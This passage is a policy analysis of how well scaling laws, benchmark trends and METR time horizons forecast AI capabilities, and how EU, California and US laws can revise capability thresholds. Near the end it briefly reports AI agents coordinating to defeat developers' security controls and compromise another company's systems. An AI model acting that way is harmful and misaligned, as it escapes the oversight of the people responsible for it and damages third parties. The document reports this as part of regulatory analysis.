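Schaeffer, Schoelkopf and colleagues (2024) identified a further problem with multiple-choice tests in *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?* They followed the calculation from loss to score on 12 benchmarks, using five model families.

Scoring a multiple-choice question starts with the probability that the model gives to the correct answer, out of everything it could write next. This probability correlates well with compute. The scorer then marks the question right if the correct option has a higher probability than every wrong option. A forecast of the score therefore also has to predict the probabilities of the wrong options.

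Suppose a model gives the correct answer a probability of 0.4. If it spreads the remaining 0.6 evenly over three wrong options, each gets 0.2 and the model answers correctly. If it puts all 0.6 on one wrong option, it answers incorrectly. The loss on the correct answer is the same in both cases.

A model can improve on the measure that scaling laws predict and still lose the mark on a multiple-choice question. In this invented example, the model assigns the remaining probability to words that aren't among the answer options.

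| | Correct option | Strongest wrong option | Loss on correct option | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small model | 0.02 | 0.01 | 3.9 | Right |
| Large model | 0.10 | 0.15 | 2.3 | Wrong |

The larger model has learned which words are plausible answers, and it now assigns a higher probability to a wrong one than to the right one.

On ARC Challenge, the school science benchmark that Meta used for its Llama 3 forecast, the probability that models assigned to the correct answer had a correlation with compute above 0.75 for about 90% of questions. That share fell to 40% when the researchers compared this probability with those of the wrong options, and it fell further when they marked each answer as right or wrong. The Brier score, a smoother measure that the 2023 paper had used to make jumps disappear, didn't restore the correlation.

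Averaging over many questions doesn't fully solve this. Extra probability on a wrong option matters only if that option is close to overtaking the correct one, so gains and losses on different questions may not cancel out. Schaeffer and colleagues suggest forecasting the probability of every wrong option on every question. They found that the probabilities of correct and incorrect options usually rise together, a pattern such forecasts could use. But for a given probability on the correct answer, the probability on the wrong ones varied by several powers of ten.

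Meta's forecast succeeded on this benchmark, so the problem doesn't make every multiple-choice forecast fail. A fitted curve can account for the probability that models usually give to wrong answers, if that pattern holds in the larger model. The 2024 study also scored models by comparing the probabilities they gave each answer, while newer tests often let a model reason in writing before it chooses. The problem matters most for forecasts that use untuned small models, which usually have to be scored by comparing probabilities.

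### Scores that fall before they rise

A jump in performance makes a forecast too low, but a reversal can make it wrong about the direction of change. OpenAI gave an example in the GPT-4 report with a task called hindsight neglect. The model reads about a bet and judges whether it was a good decision given the odds. Someone who pays $100 for a 5% chance of winning $200 has made a bad bet, even if they win. The prompt includes worked examples in which good bets win and bad bets lose, so a model can wrongly learn to judge each bet by its result.

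Larger models had been doing worse than smaller ones on this task, but GPT-4 reversed the trend. A forecaster who extended the earlier results would have predicted that more compute would make GPT-4 worse.

Hindsight neglect was one of 11 winning entries in the Inverse Scaling Prize, a contest to find tasks on which larger models do worse. In *Inverse scaling can become U-shaped* (Wei, Kim and colleagues, 2022), researchers at Google tested PaLM on all 11. PaLM was trained with about five times as much compute as any model in the contest. As model size increased, performance fell and then rose on six tasks, kept falling on four, and rose throughout on one.

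The Google team speculates that each task contains an easier task that distracts the model. A small model can do neither task, so it guesses. A medium-sized model does the distracting task well, so it gives wrong answers, while a large model can ignore the distraction. For hindsight neglect, the distracting task would be working out whether the person won.

These tasks are unusual, since the contest offered prizes from a $250,000 pool for finding them. Even on the tasks where scores recovered, the largest model often did little better than the smallest. Still, the recoveries show that a downward trend in scores is poor evidence that larger models will stay below a legal threshold.

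Some researchers have tried to build such changes of direction into the formula. Caballero, Gupta and colleagues (2022), in *Broken Neural Scaling Laws*, join several power laws with bends between them. With a flat start and one bend, their formula for a model's error reduces to

error = b × (1 + (C/d)^(1/f))^(−c × f)

Here b is the error at the start, d is the compute at which the curve bends, c sets how fast the error falls after the bend, and f sets how gradual the bend is. With more bends, the curve can fall and then rise again.

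The formula also shows why an approaching bend can be impossible to detect. If c is 0.3, the error halves with every tenfold increase in compute well past the bend. For a gradual bend, with f = 1, a model trained with a tenth of the compute at which the bend occurs makes 2.8% fewer errors than at the start, which a careful developer might notice. For a sharp bend, with f = 0.1, the improvement at the same point is less than a billionth, too small to detect with any realistic number of test questions.

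Caballero and colleagues compared their formula with four simpler ones on language tasks. Theirs extrapolated best on 75% of the tasks, and none of the others was best on more than 10%. But most of their fits included data from around a bend in the curve. When they trained models on four-digit addition, the curve bent at about 415 training examples, and they could predict the rest accurately only with results from models trained on at least 720 examples, when the jump had already begun. *Bayesian Neural Scaling Law Extrapolation with Prior-Data Fitted Networks* (2025) warns that most methods produce a single best curve even though these extrapolations are inherently uncertain.

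### How many tasks behave well

Jumps, reversals and other departures from a predictable trend appear to be common. In *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025) checked whether scores on 46 tasks from an earlier scaling study followed a straight line after a standard transformation of the loss. Only 18 (39%) did. On the other 28, scores fell with scale, changed direction, rose in an S-shape, had no trend or varied too much to show a clear line.

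That figure probably understates what a good forecaster can do. An S-shaped rise counts as irregular here, although a forecaster with enough data can fit an S-curve to it. Krajewski and colleagues, who controlled their own training runs, predicted individual benchmarks much more accurately than this figure suggests. A legislature could also choose a benchmark whose scores are known to be predictable, or an average of many benchmarks. But it would then risk choosing a test because it is predictable when another is closer to the harm the law is meant to prevent.

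Lourie and colleagues also found that small differences in method can change the trend. They compared models trained on C4, a collection of web text, with models trained on another collection called RedPajama. On a test of answering questions in conversation, the RedPajama models seemed to improve sooner when the researchers measured loss on web text, but the C4 models seemed to do so when the researchers measured loss on computer code.

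Two research teams can also get different curves from nominally the same benchmark. CommonsenseQA scores rose and fell with scale in one study and followed a clean trend in another. The first study used fewer answer options, among other differences. On BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, one study showed no trend because its models covered too narrow a range of loss. For a third benchmark, one version of the testing software contained wrong answers. A law that accepts forecasts would have to specify the software version, prompts and answer options as well as the benchmark's name.

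Training data is harder to standardise. According to *Small-Scale Experiments* (2026), models with the same loss have similar abilities even if they differ in size or architecture, as long as the mix of training data stays the same. Developers change that mix frequently, often to improve scores on particular tasks. A company that adds a lot of programming data to its next model can't safely use the relationship between loss and score it measured on the last one.

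Lourie and colleagues acknowledge that they relied on two projects, which may share biases, and that better techniques may overcome some of the problems. They advise anyone using a scaling law to check first that it holds in their own setting. A developer can do that for its small models, but not for the part of the curve it is trying to predict.

### Training and prompting that the fit left out

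Even a scaling curve that perfectly predicts the performance of pretrained models can be wrong about the finished product. DeepSeek (2025) took the pretrained version of its V3 model and applied reinforcement learning, rewarding the model mainly for correct final answers to problems in subjects such as mathematics and programming. With no additional pretraining compute, the average score on the 2024 AIME, a mathematics competition for high school students, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. Taking the most common of several answers raised it to 86.7%.

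The earlier examples used a slope of 1.5 per tenfold increase in compute. On an S-curve with that slope and no guessing floor, going from 15.6% to 77.9% would take about 90 times as much pretraining compute, or three years of growth if the compute of the largest runs grows 4.5-fold a year. The slope is invented, so these figures are only an illustration, but a forecast that ignored reinforcement learning would still have been useless for this test.

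The score also depends on the details of the training. Late in the run, DeepSeek doubled the maximum length of the model's answers to 65,536 tokens, and the score jumped. *DAPO* (2025) describes a similar experiment with a smaller pretrained model, Qwen2.5-32B, which started near 0% on the same competition. Plain reinforcement learning brought it to 30%, and five refinements, such as better handling of answers that ran too long, raised it to 50%. On the same invented curve, gaining those 20 points through pretraining would take nearly four times the compute.

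Elicitation can raise a score without further training. In the tests by Kelly and colleagues, for example, Claude Sonnet 5.5 became far more consistent at a higher reasoning effort. Prompting had similar effects on older models. PaLM had still been getting worse with size on four tasks, but this stopped on all four when Wei, Kim and colleagues added a single worked example to the prompt.

A developer cannot fully allow for this by applying every known technique to its small models, because some techniques work only on large ones. Wei, Tay and colleagues report that asking a model to reason step by step improved its answers to math word problems only in models trained with more than about 10^23 FLOP. Training models to follow instructions made those at or below 7 × 10^21 FLOP worse at new tasks, though other researchers soon got it to work on smaller models of a different design. A developer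 that had tested either technique only on small models might have left it out of its forecast.

Reinforcement learning does have scaling laws of its own. *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (2025) fits the share of problems a model solves with an S-curve:

R = R₀ + (A − R₀) / (1 + (C_mid/C)^B)

R₀ is the score before reinforcement learning, A is the ceiling, C is the compute spent on this stage, C_mid is the compute that brings the model halfway to the ceiling, and B sets the steepness of the curve. The researchers leave about the first 1,500 hours of chip time out of most of their fits, because including those results makes the curve unstable.

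The ceiling is hard to estimate from the early part of a run. For example, suppose two invented curves both start at 20% with B = 1. The first has a ceiling of 60% and reaches its halfway point after 10,000 chip-hours. The second has a ceiling of 90% and reaches its halfway point after 17,500. At 2,000 chip-hours, the scores are 26.7% and 27.2%, too close to distinguish on most tests. At 100,000 chip-hours, they are 56% and 80%.

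*How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (2026) reports that most training runs with limited compute end long before the curve flattens. The paper tests the S-curve and a simpler formula in which the score rises steadily with the logarithm of compute. Both predicted mathematics scores and average scores very reliably at up to twice the compute used in the fit. Predictions varied more for coding and planning, which are closer to the skills a hacker or an autonomous agent needs. The 2025 curves also describe performance on new problems of the same kind as those in training, so they don't directly predict how a model will do on a regulator's test.

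*Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (2026) found that among models of the same size, those with more pretraining stayed ahead after fine-tuning on puzzle solutions. The models were tiny, trained with less than a hundred-thousandth of the compute at the EU's threshold. If the result holds for large models, pretraining compute can help a regulator guess which of two models will be stronger when their developers use the same later training. Even then, it can't show whether either model will reach a fixed capability threshold.

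A correct forecast can also become outdated if the model is improved after release. A developer might accurately predict that its model will score 60%, below a legal threshold of 70%, but six months after release a new training method could push the same model over the threshold. If the model is downloadable, someone other than the developer could make that improvement.

### Forecasting a jump by fine-tuning

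Snell and colleagues have the most direct method for predicting a jump when every existing model still scores near chance. They fine-tune copies of a weak model on the task, giving each copy a different number of examples. Fine-tuned models begin to succeed at a higher loss, meaning earlier in their development, and more examples bring the starting point forward. The researchers fit this shift with

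E(D) = k × (log D)^α + c

E is the loss at which models begin to beat chance, D is the number of fine-tuning examples, and k, α and c are fitted constants. Extending the curve back to the few examples in an ordinary prompt gives the loss at which a model should begin to beat chance without fine-tuning. Unlike Van Adrichem and colleagues' hints, which make the test easier for a weak model, this method makes the model better at the test.

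The team fitted the formula to versions of a 3-billion-parameter model saved during training, then checked it against models with 7 and 13 billion parameters. The table shows how far ahead the formula could predict, with compute converted to time by assuming that it grows 4.5-fold a year.

| Benchmark | Lead in training compute | Equivalent time |
|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 4.3-fold | 12 months |
| GSM8K | 3.9-fold | 11 months |
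| CoLA (judging whether a sentence is grammatical) | 2.3-fold | 7 months |
| CommonsenseQA | 1.9-fold | 5 months |

OpenAI's forecast of GPT-4's programming score covered a thousandfold increase in compute, but OpenAI's small models could already solve some of the problems. When small models can't solve any, the best of these results gives about a year's notice, which isn't enough if a company's next model uses ten times as much compute as its last.

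Snell and colleagues count a prediction as successful if it is within 0.1 of the true loss, although many of their predictions were closer. In another experiment, they predicted that Meta's Llama 2 models would begin to solve problems from APPS, a hard programming benchmark, at a loss 0.15 below that of the 70-billion-parameter version. They converted that loss to a model size of about 325 billion parameters, with a likely range of 250 to 500 billion. By that conversion, an error of 0.1 in the loss changes the predicted model size by a factor of nearly three. Nobody could check the prediction because Meta never trained a Llama 2 model that large.

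Snell and colleagues doubt that the method will work as well for agents, which have to combine many skills, and they don't know whether it works for distilled models. For the most dangerous tasks, the method would also require a company to train models on examples of what the law is meant to prevent.

### The lines that are hardest to predict

A threshold based on a general capability score is the easiest kind to forecast, especially if the score averages many benchmarks and small models already perform well above chance. The EU's comparison with the most advanced models could use such a score. Scores on knowledge tests are also fairly predictable because they depend mostly on pretraining, as Zhang and colleagues found with MMLU-Pro.

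The least predictable thresholds require a model to finish a long task with no credit for partial success, using tools and skills that it gains mostly from reinforcement learning. Weaker models score close to zero on such tasks, so forecasters have little data to fit a trend to, and small changes in training or prompting can change the result a lot. One example is breaking into a well-defended network from start to finish. Replacing a company's research staff, one of Anthropic's thresholds, is even harder to predict because no single benchmark represents it.

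These are largely the abilities regulators care about most. Biological weapons are a partial exception, because some of the danger comes from knowledge, which ordinary tests can measure. But the laboratory trial by Hong and colleagues suggests that knowledge alone may not be enough for a novice to do the practical work. A threshold based on how much a model actually helps an attacker would be much harder to forecast than one based on virology questions.

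Forecasts of dangerous abilities are therefore more reliable when they predict danger than when they predict safety. If small models already complete parts of an attack and are improving steadily, a developer has good reason to expect that a much larger one will be dangerous. If the small models all fail, that is only weak evidence that the larger one will fail too.

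## Dated forecasts compared with what happened

A developer planning one training run can use a forecast stated in compute, but a legislature needs one stated in dates. New York's RAISE Act takes effect about 18 months after the legislature first passed it. In that time, the number of companies able to reach a capability threshold may grow from one to a dozen. The regulator therefore has to hire for the number of models the law will cover when it takes effect, rather than the number that existed at the vote.

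### Two ways to get a date

To predict a date from a curve that relates scores to compute, a forecaster must assume a rate of growth in compute and no change in training methods. Another method is to plot the best score so far against release dates and extend the trend. This includes gains from better algorithms, reinforcement learning and elicitation, and doesn't require the compute figures that companies keep secret. But the forecaster must assume that the combined pace of progress from all these sources will stay the same.

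Suppose a compute fit shows that crossing a legal line would take 100 times today's largest training run, using today's methods. If compute grows 4.5-fold a year, the wait is

log 100 / log 4.5 = 3.1 years

If algorithms also become three times as efficient every year, the wait falls to log 100 / log (4.5 × 3), or 1.8 years. A trend line fitted to past scores would give the same estimate without anyone knowing either growth rate. If efficiency then began to improve tenfold a year, models would cross the threshold after 1.2 years, about seven months earlier than the trend line's estimate.

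Trend lines usually follow the leading model, so the regulator also has to estimate how quickly other models catch up. On Epoch AI's cyber index, for example, downloadable models trailed by six to seven months.

### The 2021 forecasts for MATH and MMLU

In August 2021, Jacob Steinhardt's research group at Berkeley launched a contest to predict the best scores on four benchmarks, including MMLU and MATH, a set of mathematics competition problems. Professional forecasters entered through Hypermind, which pays people for accurate predictions. *AI forecasting one year in* (Steinhardt, 2022) compared their forecasts for June 30, 2022 with the results.

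The best MATH score was 6.9% when the contest began. The forecasters predicted it would rise to 12.7%, but it reached 50.3%. They had expected the odds of a correct answer to roughly double, but the odds rose almost fourteenfold. They had not expected a score above 50% until 2025. On MMLU they predicted 57.1%, and the best model scored 68%. Their probability distributions had treated scores as high as these as very unlikely on both benchmarks.

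The forecasters had some excuses. The MATH record came out on the forecasts' target date, and Hypermind's website limited how wide a range people could enter on some questions. But Steinhardt had also paid Samotsvety, a well-regarded forecasting group, for a 2026 MATH forecast with no such limit. The group gave only about a one-in-four chance of a score above 50.3% by then.

Some forecasts were more accurate the next year, by which time Steinhardt was also making them. *AI forecasting two years in* (Steinhardt, 2023) reports that the MATH score of 69.6% was slightly below Steinhardt's median forecast, while the MMLU score was slightly above the median forecast for that benchmark. The crowd on Metaculus, another forecasting site, did about as well as Steinhardt. Hypermind's forecasters again missed badly on MMLU.

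### A forecast for software agents

In *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities*, Pimpale, Højmark and colleagues (2025) tested six forecasting methods on 38 past models, then used one to forecast the performance of future models. That method first fits a trend between models' release dates and their Elo ratings, which are chess-style scores based on people choosing between two models' answers. It then fits a curve from Elo ratings to benchmark scores.

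In February 2025, the method predicted that at the start of 2026 the best agents would solve 87% of the tasks in SWE-Bench Verified, a software benchmark, and general agents with little elicitation would solve 54%. The leading result at the turn of the year was about 81%, which Anthropic reported for Claude Opus 4.5, so the forecast for the best agents was about 6 points too high. Pimpale and colleagues had warned that their forecasts could be too low, because their method didn't allow for recent gains from inference compute.

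The 54% forecast is harder to score because developers tune the agents behind their published results, and people can disagree about how much tuning still counts as little elicitation.

### METR's time horizon

In *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025), Kwa, West and colleagues at METR proposed measuring AI models by their time horizon, the length of task a model completes with a 50% success rate. A task's length is the time it takes a human expert. Unlike ordinary benchmark scores, the time horizon has no maximum.

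METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains how the organization measures it. METR assembles tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity that a computer can score. It pays skilled professionals to attempt most of them and averages the times of those who succeed. An agent then tries each task about six times, and METR fits a curve to the results. The curve has the form

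chance of success = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^k)

Here t is the time a human takes to do a task, h is the time horizon, and k sets how quickly the chance of success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, that chance is 50%.

OpenAI's GPT-5, released in August 2025, had a horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes at 50% success. Its horizon at 80% success was 25 minutes, according to a post in *tdko's Shortform* (tdo, 2025). Those two figures imply a k of about 0.8, and on the same curve its horizon at 99% success would be about half a minute. A law that used this measure would have to name a success rate, because at a doubling time of 3.6 months, the gap between GPT-5's 50% and 80% horizons equals about nine months of progress.

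A model with a two-hour horizon can't do every two-hour job. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third and had mixed results on the rest. The tasks come with clear instructions and need no background knowledge of a particular company or project, so METR compares the human times to those of a new hire.

### How far a seven-month trend would miss

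In March 2025, METR reported that the frontier time horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019. METR's November update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), put the doubling time at about 3.6 months.

A horizon that doubles every d months grows by a factor of 2^(T/d) over T months. The table shows how far a forecast that assumes a seven-month doubling time falls short if the true doubling time is 3.6 months throughout.

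| Months ahead | Forecast growth | Actual growth | Forecast too low by |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 1.8-fold | 3.2-fold | a factor of 1.8 |
| 12 | 3.3-fold | 10-fold | a factor of 3.1 |
| 18 | 5.9-fold | 32-fold | a factor of 5.4 |
| 24 | 10.8-fold | 102-fold | a factor of 9.4 |

If models started with a horizon of one hour, a legislature relying on the seven-month doubling trend would expect just under six hours after 18 months, but models would have reached 32 hours. The trend doesn't reach 32 hours until month 35, so the forecast would be 17 months late, nearly as long as New York took to put its law into effect.

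The actual error was smaller, an underestimate by a factor of almost four. The best public models had a horizon of about an hour in March 2025 and up to 27 hours in November 2026, when the seven-month trend gives about 7 hours. The comparison is rough because the 27-hour figure comes from a new, harder set of tasks.

Cotra (2026) points out in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* that METR's 2025 paper also included a doubling time of 118 days, based only on models since 2024. That rate gives a better forecast. Extended to November 2026, it predicts a time horizon of about 36 hours, which is a third too high. The choice between one year of data and six affected the forecast far more than the method of fitting the line did.

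Measuring long horizons has become difficult too. METR estimated a 12-hour horizon for Claude Opus 4.6 in early 2026, with a 95% range from 5.3 to 66 hours. At the current pace, that range covers 13 months of progress. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) reports that people had completed timed runs of only 5 of the 31 tasks longer than eight hours. The human times for the other 26 were estimates.

The doubling time is more certain than the horizons themselves. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) added uncertainty about how long the tasks take humans, and the doubling time always changed by less than 10%. A systematic error in those human times could shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, equivalent to about four months of progress at the current pace.

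However, multiplying a task's length by the same factor may not always add the same amount of difficulty. Fithian (2026, *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*) reanalyzed 228 tasks and 26 models and found that 2-minute and 30-minute tasks are almost equally hard for AI. Going from 3 to 30 minutes is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours. This may have made some earlier progress look faster than it was, but it can't explain the growth since March 2025, because the best models already had time horizons above 30 minutes by then.

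### Todd's review

In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) scored 18 months of forecasts, including Todd's own. In August 2025, Todd predicted that the best model would score 32% on FrontierMath by the end of 2026 and 97% in 2030. Models reached 40% by the end of 2025 and 94% by September 2026. Todd had been more optimistic than most forecasters on the same panel.

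Models also improved faster than forecast on LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming benchmark. Todd predicted a score of 23% by the end of 2026, but models reached 53% a year before that. Most of the panel expected METR's 80% time horizon to reach three hours by the end of 2026, but models reached that in April. Todd's prediction of six hours was still on track in October.

The forecasts were furthest off in research mathematics. In a December 2024 survey, more than 1,000 AI researchers estimated when AI would solve an unsolved problem such as one of the Millennium Prize problems, which each carry a $1 million prize. Their median estimate was about 2054. Todd writes that AI seems to have solved one in September 2026, although formal validation could take several years. Todd had given a 7% chance of this happening by the end of 2027.

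Todd blames two mistakes. In early 2025, nobody knew whether the faster progress since 2024 would last, so many of Todd's forecasts fell halfway between the old trend and the new one. Todd also assumed that low scores would rise in a straight line. A rise from 2% to 4% is a doubling, so the comparable rise from 10% is to about 20%, not 12%. The MATH forecasters of 2021 seem to have made a similar mistake.

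### The direction of the errors

The table compares these forecasts with the results. One row covers AI 2027, a 2025 scenario of very rapid AI progress. The year Cotra's forecast covers isn't over, so that row shows the longest time horizon METR had reported by November.

| Who made the forecast | What it covered | Forecast | Result | Error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hypermind, 2021 | MATH, June 2022 | 12.7% | 50.3% | Too slow |
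| Hypermind, 2021 | MMLU, June 2022 | 57.1% | 68% | Too slow |
| Hypermind, 2021 | Recognizing deliberately altered images, June 2022 | 70.4% | Somewhat lower | Too fast |
| Steinhardt, 2022 | MATH, June 2023 | Just above the result | 69.6% | Slightly too fast |
| AI researchers, 2024 | AI solves a famous open mathematics problem | About 2054 | Apparently September 2026 | Too slow |
| Pimpale and colleagues, 2025 | SWE-Bench Verified, start of 2026 | 87% | About 81% | Too fast |
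| AI 2027, 2025 | SWE-Bench Verified, August 2025 | 85% | 75% | Too fast |
| Todd, 2025 | FrontierMath, end of 2026 | 32% | 94% by September | Too slow |
| Todd, 2025 | LiveCodeBench Pro, end of 2026 | 23% | 53% a year early | Too slow |
| Most of Todd's panel, 2025 | 80% time horizon, end of 2026 | 3 hours | Reached in April | Too slow |
| Cotra, January 2026 | 50% time horizon, end of 2026 | 24 hours | Up to 27 hours in November | Close so far |

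Forecasts that underestimated progress missed by much more than those that overestimated it. The overestimates for SWE-Bench Verified were off by 6 and 10 points, while Todd's underestimate for FrontierMath was off by 62. The list isn't a random sample, though, because people tend to review forecasts after a surprise.

Superforecasters, who have the best records on geopolitical questions, did worse than AI experts in both Steinhardt's comparison and Todd's. In a 2022 tournament, they initially gave a 5% chance that the best MATH score would exceed 55% in 2024. The best score passed 55% by June 2023. The experts may have done better partly because some of them probably knew about the 50.3% result when they answered, while the superforecasters apparently didn't.

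Company leaders were slightly too optimistic. Todd found that what they expected within six months tended to take six to 18 months. The AI 2027 scenario was also among the better forecasts. Events moved at 70% to 90% of the pace it predicted, although Anthropic earned more revenue than the scenario predicted for the leading AI company.

Forecasts that extended recent trends did well, and forecasts that progress would return to its older pace have been wrong so far. *METR Time Horizons*, a forum post from early 2026, calculated that time horizons were growing tenfold a year and predicted a slowdown in 2026 or 2027. In November, horizons were doubling every 3.6 months, which is still tenfold growth a year.

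### Where progress was slower

In 2025, several people expected software agents to improve faster than they did. *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 and 2025 so far*, another forum post, had treated an eight-hour time horizon by August 2025 as a real possibility, but GPT-5's was just over two hours. A commenter in the thread that tdo started read AI 2027's graph as showing an 80% horizon of four hours by the end of 2025. By Todd's account, models didn't reach three hours until April 2026.

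The pace of progress also depends on the kind of task. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* found that progress had sped up on three of four measures, mainly in programming and mathematics. Those subjects suit reinforcement learning because their answers are easy to check. A legislature shouldn't assume that progress has sped up as much on tasks without checkable answers, such as planning a laboratory project.

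Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compared trend-based estimates of AI's time horizon (the length of task it can complete at a given success rate) with figures that OpenAI and Google published on their own staff's use of AI. At 80% success, the estimates were 33 times the horizon that OpenAI measured on real work and 41 times the one at Google. Faisal (2026), in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, gives the real-work horizons as about 16 minutes at OpenAI and 9 minutes at Google.

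METR's trend can still be right about its own tasks, which METR describes as much cleaner than most paid work. But if a law's threshold refers to real work, a date taken from the benchmark trend could be about 18 months too early, since growth by a factor of 33 takes that long at 3.6 months per doubling. Naam also found that the gap was widening, which would make the error larger.

### Whether past errors give honest ranges

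The 2023 results fell within Steinhardt's ranges, after the large miss of 2022 had shown how fast scores could move. Hypermind's forecasters had seen the same miss but still gave too narrow a range for MMLU. Results fell within the stated ranges for three of Todd's formal forecasts and outside them for two, both times because progress was faster than forecast.

The two doubling times in METR's 2025 paper would have given a fair range for time horizons. They give 7 to 36 hours for November 2026, and the result was 27. Cotra's forecasts show the risk of overcorrecting. In January 2026, Cotra forecast 15 to 40 hours for the end of the year (20th to 80th percentile), then raised the forecast to more than 100 after Claude Opus 4.6 reached 12 hours in February. The November result falls within the January range, though Cotra was forecasting results on tasks like those in METR's older set.

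A range that wide makes it hard for a legislature to plan. Suppose it sets a threshold at eight times the best current horizon, which is three doublings away. The leading model would cross it in 11 months at the November rate and in 21 months at the old one. If the law takes 18 months to come into force, the first covered model might arrive seven months before the duties begin or three months after.

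Forecasts of more distant events change even faster. In August 2026, the most bullish author at the AI Futures Project, which wrote AI 2027, gave even odds that AI able to replace a company's human researchers would arrive before 2029. By November 10, in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) all expected such AI in 2027 unless developers deliberately slowed down. A bill based on the August forecast would probably still have been in committee when the forecast changed.

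## Definitions that can be corrected when a forecast is wrong

Forecasts can change faster than a bill can pass, so it matters how quickly someone can change a definition once it is law. The Institute for Law & AI (LawAI) argues that every threshold eventually becomes obsolete and that drafters should make definitions quick and easy to update. Existing laws and bills differ in who can update a definition, how long it takes and in which direction the threshold can move.

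### Who can change the line

Article 51(3) of the EU AI Act requires the European Commission to amend the Act's thresholds when they no longer reflect the state of the art, for example because algorithms or hardware have become more efficient. The Commission does this through a delegated act, a regulation it can adopt without a new law being passed. The European Parliament and the Council, which represents the member states' governments, have three months to object, and either can extend the period to six. The Commission can also add benchmarks this way, so it could supplement the compute presumption with a capability score like the one Hobbhahn and colleagues designed.

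The Commission does not appear to have changed the 10^25 figure yet, and it would first have to decide whether to raise or lower it. The chairs of the code of practice worried that the presumption would soon cover hundreds of models, which is a reason to raise the figure, but Anthropic's disclosure about its efficient models is a reason to lower it. These concerns could both be right, in which case no single number would address both.

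California's SB 53 doesn't let any agency change the definitions. The state's Department of Technology has to recommend updates by January 1, 2027, and every year after, but only the legislature can adopt them. An ordinary bill passed in 2027 would take effect in January 2028. If training efficiency improves threefold a year, a threshold that was right when the department recommended it would be three times too high by then. A threshold set by a European delegated act that took the full six months would be 1.7 times too high.

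California considered faster ways to update its definition of a covered model. SB 1047, which was vetoed, would have required a state agency to update it by regulation every year, with a board's approval. An early version of SB 53 would have given the Attorney General a narrower power.

The FRONTIER Act, a bill in Congress, would let an official raise its thresholds but not lower them. *FRONTIER Act Section by Section* (2026), a summary of the July version by the office of Rep. Trahan, one of the bill's sponsors, explains that a new Under Secretary of Commerce could increase the compute, revenue and spending thresholds by rule. That would help if the law covered too many models, but it would not address the problem that Anthropic's Sam McCandlish described, in which capable models fall below the threshold.

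| Law or bill | Who can change the compute line | Timing |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | The Commission, unless Parliament or the Council objects | When necessary, with three to six months for objections |
| SB 1047 (vetoed) | A state agency, with a board's approval | Every year |
| SB 53 | The legislature | After a yearly report, if it passes a bill |
| FRONTIER Act, July 2026 | An Under Secretary of Commerce, upward only | Reviews at least every two years, according to PolicyRisk's *HR9925* |

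### What California's reviewers have to consider

The text of SB 53's review duty, in Public.Law's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.14*, says that "frontier model" should apply to models "at the frontier of artificial intelligence development". So the goal is relative although the number is fixed, and the yearly review is supposed to supply the movement. The department has to take into account:

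- similar thresholds in international standards and federal law, matching any federal definition as far as SB 53's purposes allow
- the views of academics, companies, the open-source community and government bodies
- how early a developer can tell whether the law will cover it, preferably before training or release
- how simple it is to work out whether a model or developer is covered
- whether people other than the developer can verify the answer

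Consultation applies to any definition, but the other criteria favor some kinds over others.

| Criterion | Fixed compute line | One tenth of the largest run | Fixed danger level |
|---|---|---|---|
| Matches other laws | Well: New York also uses 10^26 | Poorly: no current law uses it | Poorly: companies use such levels, but few laws do |
| Early answer | Yes, from the planned run | Yes, if a regulator publishes the current line | Only through a forecast |
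| Simple | Yes | Fairly, but the line keeps moving | No: it needs a test, a pass mark and rules on elicitation |
| Outsiders can check | With chip suppliers' records | Also requires checking the largest run | With access to the model, though experts may disagree |

A fixed compute threshold does best on the five criteria, but the criteria don't include whether the definition covers the models most likely to cause harm. The California Department of Technology can still consider this, because the statute requires it to assess recent evidence relevant to the law's purposes. However, the department agreed to review only public comments it received before June 1, 2026, six months before McCandlish's statement, so its consultation closed too early to include the best evidence.

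By these criteria, lowering the compute threshold is the easiest change to defend. Legislators proposed doing so on December 7, before the department's first report was due.

### California's November report and December bills

Governor Newsom commissioned a separate review in September through the State of California's *Executive Order N-9-26* (2026). The order cited AI agents that had worked, sometimes together, to defeat their developers' security measures. The resulting report, "AI Safety in 2026 and Beyond", came out on November 18. The Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026) lists the report's recommendations, which include wider incident reporting, independent testing throughout development and a power to order emergency shutdowns. The state would also be able to cap recursive self-improvement, in which an AI model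 designs its own successor without human input.

The report also recommends baseline standards for all AI companies, which would make the definition matter less. McCandlish had complained that the 10^26 threshold left an incident involving Hugging Face outside the rules. Newsweek's *California Unveils AI Bills as States Tighten Rules* (2026) quotes a lawyer who says that hundreds of AI agents coordinated in that incident to get around security controls and compromise another company's systems. If every developer had to report serious incidents, the size of the training run wouldn't matter for reporting. The state would still need a threshold for its more expensive measures, since it can't station an evaluator at every startup.

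Two of the December bills would lower that threshold to 10^25. One of them, AB 1 (the ASSURE Act), would rewrite SB 53. In *RTFB*, Mowshowitz (2026) summarizes it as SB 53 with the lower threshold, stronger enforcement, evaluators embedded in companies, and recursive self-improvement added to the list of catastrophic risks.

SB 27, the Keeping Human Control of AI Act, is meant to slow AI development. *Analyzing SB 27* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) explains that the bill would cap the share of computing power that a "very large frontier developer" can use for frontier research, and make such a developer wait before using a new frontier model to automate that research. Both rules would start on April 1, 2027, but the bill leaves the size of the cap and the length of the wait blank. A developer is very large if it has trained a model with more than 10^25 operations and spent more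 than $1 billion on frontier AI research and development in the past 12 months.

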